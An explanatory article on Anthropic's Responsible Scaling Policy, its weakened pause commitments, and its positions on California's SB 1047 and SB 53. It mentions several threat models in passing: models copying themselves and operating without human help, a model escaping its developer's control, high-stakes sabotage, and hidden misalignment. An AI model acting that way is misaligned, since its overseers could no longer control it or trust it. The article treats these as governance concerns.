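# Anthropic on AI pauses and regulation: SB 1047, SB 53 and the Responsible Scaling Policy

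## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its promise to pause

Anthropic is an American AI company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. It makes the Claude models and holds that such models could cause catastrophes. Amodei (2026) reconciles the two in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by arguing that a company that builds AI carefully can lower the risk from everybody's models, because rivals copy practices that win recruits and customers. He calls this the "Race to the Top". People dispute how far this theory restrains Anthropic itself, mostly over the company's promise to pause, its dealings over two Californian bills (SB 1047 and SB 53), and Amodei's views on slowing down.

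The models in question are frontier models, the most capable of their time. Under SB 53, a broadly trained model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from an AI model, and each law or policy sets its own threshold. Anthropic's 2023 threshold was thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

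In 2023, Anthropic promised a conditional pause, meaning that it would stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. A general pause would halt frontier development at every company, by agreement or by law. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he argues for pacing, his word since September 2026 for slowing capability gains without halting training.

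This debate reflects an older disagreement among people who take the risks seriously, over whether to ask for what they think safety requires or for what companies and legislatures will accept. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, leans towards what is feasible. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes him as saying that strong political will to slow AI down might change his view, but that without it "overreaching" can be harmful. One reader, I.M.J. McInnis, replied that political will depends partly on what developers do. On that view, a company that keeps calling a pause unrealistic makes a pause less likely.

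### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The RSP is a safety framework, a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says it was the first such framework from an AI company and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy was voluntary, but SB 53 later created a legal duty to follow published frameworks.

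Anthropic (2023) modelled the scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The scheme's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) rise with a model's capabilities. ASL-1 covers models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its own Claude 2, covers models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as providing bioweapons information that is too unreliable to be useful in practice. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

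Each level carried two sets of safeguards. Containment measures governed whether Anthropic could train or keep a model at all, since someone might steal it. ASL-3 required security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to get the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and states could get them only at significant expense. Deployment measures governed the model's use by customers and staff. Based on this structure, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

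The test for autonomy shows how this was supposed to work. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, each of which it expected to take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that spreads to badly protected machines, and another was to exploit a database flaw for free access to a mock service. The model got ten tries at each task, at roughly $1,000 a try. A single success counted as a pass, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved to do much better. Passing half the tasks set off the alarm, so a model that passed three of the five partway through training would have triggered it.

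The next step depended on the state of Anthropic's security. If the ASL-3 containment measures were ready, the company would activate them and continue training. If they were not, it would stop training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it would write better tests, amend the policy with board approval and resume. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay stopped until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. Even with good security, the company could not deploy an ASL-3 model until experts of the calibre of outside specialists had spent dozens of hours per topic trying and failing to get seriously dangerous help from it.

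Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. It aimed to set the test threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern, so that the tests would give early warning. A model that fell just short of the threshold at one test would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the level of concern at the next. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

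Anthropic did not always meet these requirements. Its public log of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists lapses from the first year: one round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these lapses posed at most minimal risk to safety, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

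### What versions 2.0 to 2.2 changed

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the promise to pause but relaxed many of the procedures around it. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin and the fixed tests, and instead asked its staff to make a case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. It added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. It also reduced the autonomy threshold to a "checkpoint". Under this version, the three passes in the example above would have led to further testing and faster preparation, but not to an automatic stop.

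In a less noticed change, version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

Version 2.1 (March 2025) split the AI research threshold in two and dropped the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. Version 2.2 came in May 2025, the month Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, and it widened the range of insiders whose thefts ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Anthropic argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to come through jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than through theft. That argument is reasonable, though the timing fits Mowshowitz's complaint that requirements changed when they became inconvenient. The main promise did not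 change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in version 2.1, opens by describing itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and version 2.2 repeats the words.

### Version 3.0: separate plans for the company and the industry

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on a table of four capability thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for a model to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automated research in key fields such as AI. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it believes the whole industry should do.

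Anthropic's own commitments on known chemical and biological weapons nearly match its recommendations for the industry, because it already has the protections and commits to keeping them. The two differ on automated research. Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about Level 4 on the scale of RAND, an American research institute. Level 4 is designed to resist theft by states. Anthropic promises substantial work toward that standard, including exploratory security projects and logs of all critical development activity, but declines to guarantee that it will meet it.

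Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the missing guarantee. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with dates. Anthropic says it will grade itself openly on these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks by January 2027 that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. The goals can therefore be concrete enough to check, although Anthropic does the checking itself.

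Risk Reports come out every three to six months. They cover released models and internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and they must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, divides its case on misaligned models (models with aims their makers did not intend) into eight claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and then lists ways the case could be wrong. If Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

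Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and publish their comments. Since version 3.2 (April 2026), the Trust can also require a review and must approve the reviewers.

### When Anthropic would still delay

The promise to pause survives only in an appendix on competitors. It has three scenarios.

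| Scenario | What must hold | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
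| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, and to delay until it can |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

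Anthropic has made no promise to delay in the case that worries most people, where several companies are close together and one of them is careless, because it is then not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all safe. The promise also doesn't apply when the evidence is uncertain, since both of the delaying scenarios require clear or strong evidence about other companies' secrets. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

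Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) leaves the three scenarios unchanged, but it also says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic had added this clarification in version 3.1 and said that it did not significantly change the policy's substance. That seems right, because a company is always free to consider pausing. Anthropic used that freedom when it delayed a frontier model's general release by at least six weeks, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November.

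The definition of "highly capable" changed more. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By version 3.4 it could be met in either of two ways: Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or Anthropic observed or expected a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owed a lot to automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If training compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Progress that holds steady only because of AI tools does not count.

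In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true. But if a highly capable model is now imminent, the first row of the table is half satisfied, and whether Anthropic must delay depends on whether it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

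### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stops to build better safeguards while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence over the others and its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

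When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it also described what had gone wrong with the old scheme. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not say that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that it was high. By the time slower laboratory trials finished, there were stronger models. Meanwhile, policy in Washington had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. No single company could achieve some of the higher safeguards, and RAND describes its Level 5 security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it said that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

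The main argument depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier reducing the total risk. There is some evidence that it does, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. But if rivals copy what Anthropic does, they may also copy its retreat. The argument is also weakest when Anthropic is ahead, because a leader can stop for a while and still be near the front. Anthropic more or less admits this in the first row of the appendix.

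### Was the reason already available in 2023?

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the promise was never absolute. Anthropic could always revise the policy, he writes, and the text always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He grants that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

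The 2023 text supports the first half of this better than the second. Anthropic did reserve the right to amend the policy, through its board, but said it expected most changes to be incremental. The policy's only exception based on other developers' conduct was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added the broader clause about ordinary competitors a year later, in version 2.0.

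In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic said it might lower a model's safety level if defences improved or if dangerous information became widely available, but that rivals' models could not count towards this. It wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous, and that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The footnote is about how to measure risk and does not cover what Anthropic should do if pausing would mean losing its position. But it shows that Anthropic had thought about competitors who did not hold back, and had decided not to use them as an excuse.

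The same reasoning was available in 2023, when Anthropic also knew that the higher safeguards would be difficult. Its first policy guessed that ASL-4 security would need new research and several years of planning, and Anthropic now says it recognised at the time that some later measures might be impossible alone. It was betting that governments would have stepped in by the time it needed them. Between 2023 and 2026, it learned that the bet was failing. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, says, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". That is a fair reason for changing a plan, but a less comfortable one for withdrawing a promise to hold back, since such a promise is most useful when others do not hold back.

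### The broken promise

Hardly anyone in this argument wants Anthropic to pause simply because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, one of the company's most persistent critics, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects that people had relied on it. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often when he pressed them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art. When a critic publicly complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic pointed to the bold type on the policy's second page and called such criticism lazy.

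Habryka exempts Karnofsky, whom he remembers as consistently more guarded. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is less forgiving, and points out that Karnofsky wrote *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

Private conversations are hard to check, but Anthropic said similar things to a government. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies, described the pause commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of an RSP that the company was adopting unilaterally. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, alleges that Anthropic and its staff used the commitment to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. Drake Thomas of Anthropic agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, but said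 the voluntary version was supposed to make binding rules more likely by showing that they could work. He also conceded that the company's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved, which he attributed to "pretty poor judgement", including his own.

The charge therefore holds up in its moderate form. Anthropic followed its amendment procedure, and Mowshowitz credits it for announcing the change before any model had forced a decision. But it had also let people believe something stronger than the procedure guaranteed, which makes its future promises less credible. Mowshowitz now treats every statement in the policy as an intention, and he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real expense to itself.

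Williams and Freund reacted similarly at first but became more favourable. They say Anthropic's baseline used to be strong safeguards, which it might lower if rivals lagged, and is now weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals keep up or if it has a clear lead. They think this makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will cut their own commitments without adding Anthropic's new reporting. They also object that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself, when it could have promised, for example, minimum staffing for its safety goals. But they note that Anthropic has not lowered any existing safeguard, and that no other frontier company explains its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept.

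Williams and Freund are calm partly because they never expected a pause. But they also argue that if Anthropic is right that no developer can safely stop alone, the remedy is regulation that binds all developers, and Anthropic should be pushing for it harder than anyone. They acknowledge that the politics are difficult but still find that Anthropic's efforts "lag behind what its own logic suggests".

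## SB 1047: what Anthropic asked California to change

In February 2024, well before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required the largest developers to have safety frameworks like the RSP. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. Anthropic then told the Assembly that it would not support the bill without substantial changes. It got roughly half of the changes it wanted, and wrote that the amended bill was probably worth having.

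### The bill before August 2024

Anthropic objected to the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That version applied to "covered models", meaning models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill aimed to prevent mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also aimed to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. A catch-all clause added other harms of similar gravity.

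Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling one of these harms. The bill's only explanation of this phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The developer had to describe the tests and results that would provide this assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 an outside auditor had to check it.

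A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued standards, reviewed the certifications and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. Developers only had to "consider" its guidance, but the Attorney General could sue over any breach of the bill, whether or not anyone had been harmed. From 2026, the penalty for a first violation could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

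Pre-harm enforcement is the state's power to sue or penalise a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. But under the July text, a court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

### The letter of July 2024

On 23 July Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as it stood, but agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that frontier developers should have a safety plan, be honest about it, and have an incentive to make it work. Anthropic wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk, and that its own RSP had proved a reasonable burden over two product launches.

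Anthropic wanted to remove or rewrite three kinds of provision. It mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, because it thought the state would punish companies for departing from standards that nobody had yet worked out. It also opposed the Frontier Model Division and the new powers for the Attorney General and Labor Commissioner. The Division had a broad and vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models, and Anthropic said its decisions might depend on its political agenda. Finally, Anthropic wanted to drop provisions that would do little to prevent catastrophes, such as rules on pricing and a requirement that cloud companies check their customers.

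In place of pre-harm enforcement, Anthropic proposed a deterrence model:

1. Anyone developing a model that costs more than $100 million to train must publish a safety plan, but the developer decides what goes into it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state enforces only honesty and transparency. It makes sure that the plan is public and that the company does not misrepresent how far it follows it.
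3. If a catastrophe occurs, and the plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed, the developer shares the liability, even if somebody else misused the model.

The third step would have treated AI differently from most products. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. Anthropic argued that AI developers can in principle train a model to refuse destructive requests, and therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

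Anthropic's detailed amendments were a little stricter than this outline. The state could also have sued a company that failed to implement its own plan, or acted against an imminent catastrophic risk. But a company that wrote a weak plan and followed it would have faced little legal risk until something went badly wrong. Anthropic promised to support the bill only if legislators made all of its changes. If they made only some, it said it "may or may not" support the bill.

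### Would liability have been enough?

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, compared Anthropic's proposal to banning the US drug regulator from requiring clinical trials. Lawsuits are useless after a disaster that nobody recovers from, and even a disaster that society survives can cost far more than the company that caused it can pay.

A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage that its model contributes to, so the threat of liability gives it a good reason to take care. If the damage is $400 billion, it can lose at most $5 billion, or 1.25% of the total. If its poor safeguards create a 1% chance of the larger disaster, spending $200 million to remove that chance would prevent $4 billion of expected damage (1% of $400 billion). But the company's own expected loss is at most $50 million (1% of $5 billion), so on purely financial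 grounds it would not spend the money. Anthropic's version would have weakened the incentive further, since the developer would only share liability, and only if its plan was substandard and had contributed to the catastrophe.

A few smaller disasters might make developers careful before a huge one became possible. But capabilities could improve so fast that the first catastrophe is also one of the largest.

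The same arithmetic is a problem for the July bill, though. Its first fine on a $100 million model would have been at most $10 million, and in this example even an expected loss of $50 million doesn't change the company's decision. Fines would have been higher for repeated violations and more expensive models, and a public lawsuit does other damage. Still, the example supports strong measures before harm, such as compulsory insurance or a power to stop a release, more than it supports the particular fines in SB 1047.

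Anthropic first replied that nobody yet knew what the best precautions were. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the RSP, and applying it to a single product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. A regulator could easily have required the wrong things and locked the industry into them. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but the July bill let developers choose their own tests and only required them to consider official guidance. Anthropic worried that guidance from an agency that advised the Attorney General on whom to sue would not stay optional in practice. That seems plausible, but under Anthropic's own proposal, a court would still have had to decide after a catastrophe what best practice had been, probably with less technical expertise than a specialised agency.

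The second reply, a political one, comes from Amodei in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024. He describes a company that has to hire ten lawyers to fill in forms and run tests on something that is clearly not dangerous. He expects six months of this to produce a groundswell against the rules and then a "durable consensus against regulation". He calls badly designed regulation the worst enemy of people who want real accountability. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can check whether it would have provoked such a backlash. Amodei also says that companies can't be trusted to keep to voluntary plans. That is a reason for someone to enforce the plans before a catastrophe, which Anthropic's letter would have allowed, but it doesn't settle who makes sure that the plans are adequate.

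### What the amendments changed

Wiener accepted many of the changes, and the Appropriations Committee passed the amended bill on 15 August. Calvin, who wrote *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for one of the bill's sponsors, credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, so Anthropic was not the only influence. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with his overview and the text the Legislature passed two weeks later.

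| Anthropic's request | Result | What the bill then provided |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly granted | The Division went, but the existing Government Operations Agency took over its guidance and thresholds and gained power to write binding rules for auditors |
| Limit suits before harm to missing, ignored or misrepresented plans and imminent catastrophes | Partly granted | Civil penalties on developers for safety violations required actual harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could seek court orders over any violation |
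| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Granted | "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", and the plan's quality became one of four factors |
| Remove the uniform pricing rules | Granted | No pricing rules |
| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Refused | The checks stayed |
| Protect only developers' own employees as whistleblowers, and only for reports about their safety plans | Mostly refused | Contractors' staff kept their protection, as did reports of dangerous models that broke no law, but contractors no longer needed their own reporting systems |
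| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused | The deadline stayed at 72 hours |
| Remove references to perjury | Granted | Developers submitted ordinary statements of compliance |
| Relax the demand for precise, repeatable tests set out before training | Partly granted | Developers recorded the specific tests before release, still in enough detail for others to repeat them |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever was greater | Partly granted | A $10 million minimum, without the 10% rule |

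Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic had persuaded California to remove the threat of legal action by the Attorney General. This overstates the change, because the Attorney General could still sue. The July bill required harm or imminent danger for court orders but not for fines. The final bill reversed this, so the Attorney General could seek court orders earlier, but Calvin notes that California courts grant them only to prevent irreparable injury, so they remained hard to obtain. The final bill also moved the first compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026.

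Tegmark had accused Anthropic of a "cynical procedural move", alleging that its amendments touched on every committee's remit and so gave each a new chance to kill the bill. But according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 3, and it went to the Assembly floor without returning to any other committee.

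### The letter of August 2024

Amodei signed the next letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) placed the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain. It considered the burden on companies like itself feasible, and thought the bill would stop developers from misleading the public about their safety plans, which nothing prevented at the time.

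Anthropic still worried that audits could bring back enforcement before any harm had occurred, though it did not expect this. The Government Operations Agency would write non-binding guidance for developers but binding rules for their auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its vague duty of reasonable care. Anthropic also thought the Attorney General's power to seek court orders could be overused, and it repeated its complaints about the customer checks required of cloud providers, the reporting deadline and the whistleblower provisions. It judged these burdens manageable if the state applied the law with restraint.

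The letter also set out three elements that Anthropic considered essential to any law on frontier models. First, companies should be open about their safety practices. Second, they should have incentives to make those practices effective, because with transparency alone a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. Anthropic suggested creating these incentives through liability, private regulators or the regulation of insurance, so by August it no longer presented liability as the only answer. Third, the law should do as little collateral damage as possible.

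Anthropic wrote that prescriptive rules might make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, and pointed to aircraft and cars as mature industries where such rules often work. The same letter said that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, so if both estimates were right, it could have become possible up to two years before prescriptive rules made more sense.

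Anthropic never formally endorsed SB 1047 or asked Newsom to sign it, and it offered its principles for use whether or not the bill became law. McKay's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill* quotes Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, as saying that the letter "isn't an endorsement" but a view of the costs and benefits. This was consistent with Anthropic's position in July, when it promised support only in return for all the changes it requested. But it meant the developer most favourable to the bill gave the governor an assessment rather than a recommendation. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, simply said that the bill should pass.

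### How Anthropic differed from the bill's opponents

Most of the industry wanted no such law from California. OpenAI argued that it would stifle innovation and drive companies out of the state, and that the federal government should deal with risks to national security. According to ThePrint, Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work, and asked Newsom to veto the bill (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Pluribus News reported that eight Democratic members of Congress from California told Newsom they would support a veto.

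Anthropic shared some of these concerns. It also said that safety science was immature, that the cloud checks duplicated federal requirements, and that the Division might harm start-ups. But it accepted a state law because it doubted that Congress would act in time, and it wanted developers to face more liability for catastrophes. Amodei later dismissed the warnings about companies leaving California as mostly "nonsense", since the bill applied to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based.

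Anthropic lobbied against SB 1047's main mechanism for acting before a disaster, and said it would withhold its support unless that mechanism changed. Critics say that it lobbied against the bill, but it did not lobby for the bill to fail. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said, hesitantly, that it was better than nothing. Wiener called the amendments he accepted "very reasonable" and believed that he had met the company's core concerns.

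### The votes and the veto

According to the legislative record, the Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9 the next day. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave slightly different counts on the day of each vote, 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to the most basic functions of a large model.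 He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's objections differed from Anthropic's. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he criticised the size threshold, which Anthropic wanted to keep. After the veto, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called the bill imperfect but described the company as "positive about it overall". The piece also rejected regulating consumer AI by its use. A general chatbot can summarise documents or, in principle, help with a catastrophic attack, so Anthropic thought it made more sense to regulate the underlying model. Such models also need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, which makes them easier to track than their many uses.

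Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these points while there was time to amend it. If Newsom's stated reasons were his real ones, the August concessions were never likely to win his signature, because they addressed other people's objections. They may have helped in the Assembly, but the bill had already been passing comfortably. Wiener and Anthropic both drew on the experience the following year, and Anthropic (2025) cited the lessons of SB 1047 when it endorsed his next attempt, SB 53.

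## SB 53: the disclosure law Anthropic endorsed

In May 2025, between the veto of SB 1047 and the passage of SB 53, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters feared that differing state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. On 5 June, Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times*, writing that ten years was far too long when AI might change the world within two. He argued that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave states unable to act, with no national policy to fall back on.

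Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. It would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do to reduce them. He accepted that such a standard could override, or preempt, state laws, but he opposed preempting them without replacing them. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Eight days later, Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was turning SB 53 into a disclosure law for the largest AI companies. He drew on a report by experts Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

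### What the law requires

SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

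SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which it calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. But the law sets no standard for any of this. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September.

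The other main duties are:

- **Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators.
- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
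- **Internal use.** A large developer must send the same office confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

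Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Whistleblowers can bring their own cases over retaliation, according to the law firm Steptoe. The maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.02% for one with $5 billion. An earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum and a $100 million revenue threshold, so a fine could have reached 10% of revenue for a company at the threshold. Fines for several violations could add up, but a single fine would be a small cost for a company in a hurry to release a model. Business groups still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have 60 days to correct mistakes.

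### The cuts and Anthropic's endorsement

Legislators had narrowed the bill considerably by the September hearing. The Assembly Committee's staff listed these changes among others.

| Subject | Earlier version | Version before the committee in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
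| Changing which developers the law covers | The Attorney General could do it by regulation | The Department of Technology advises the Legislature |
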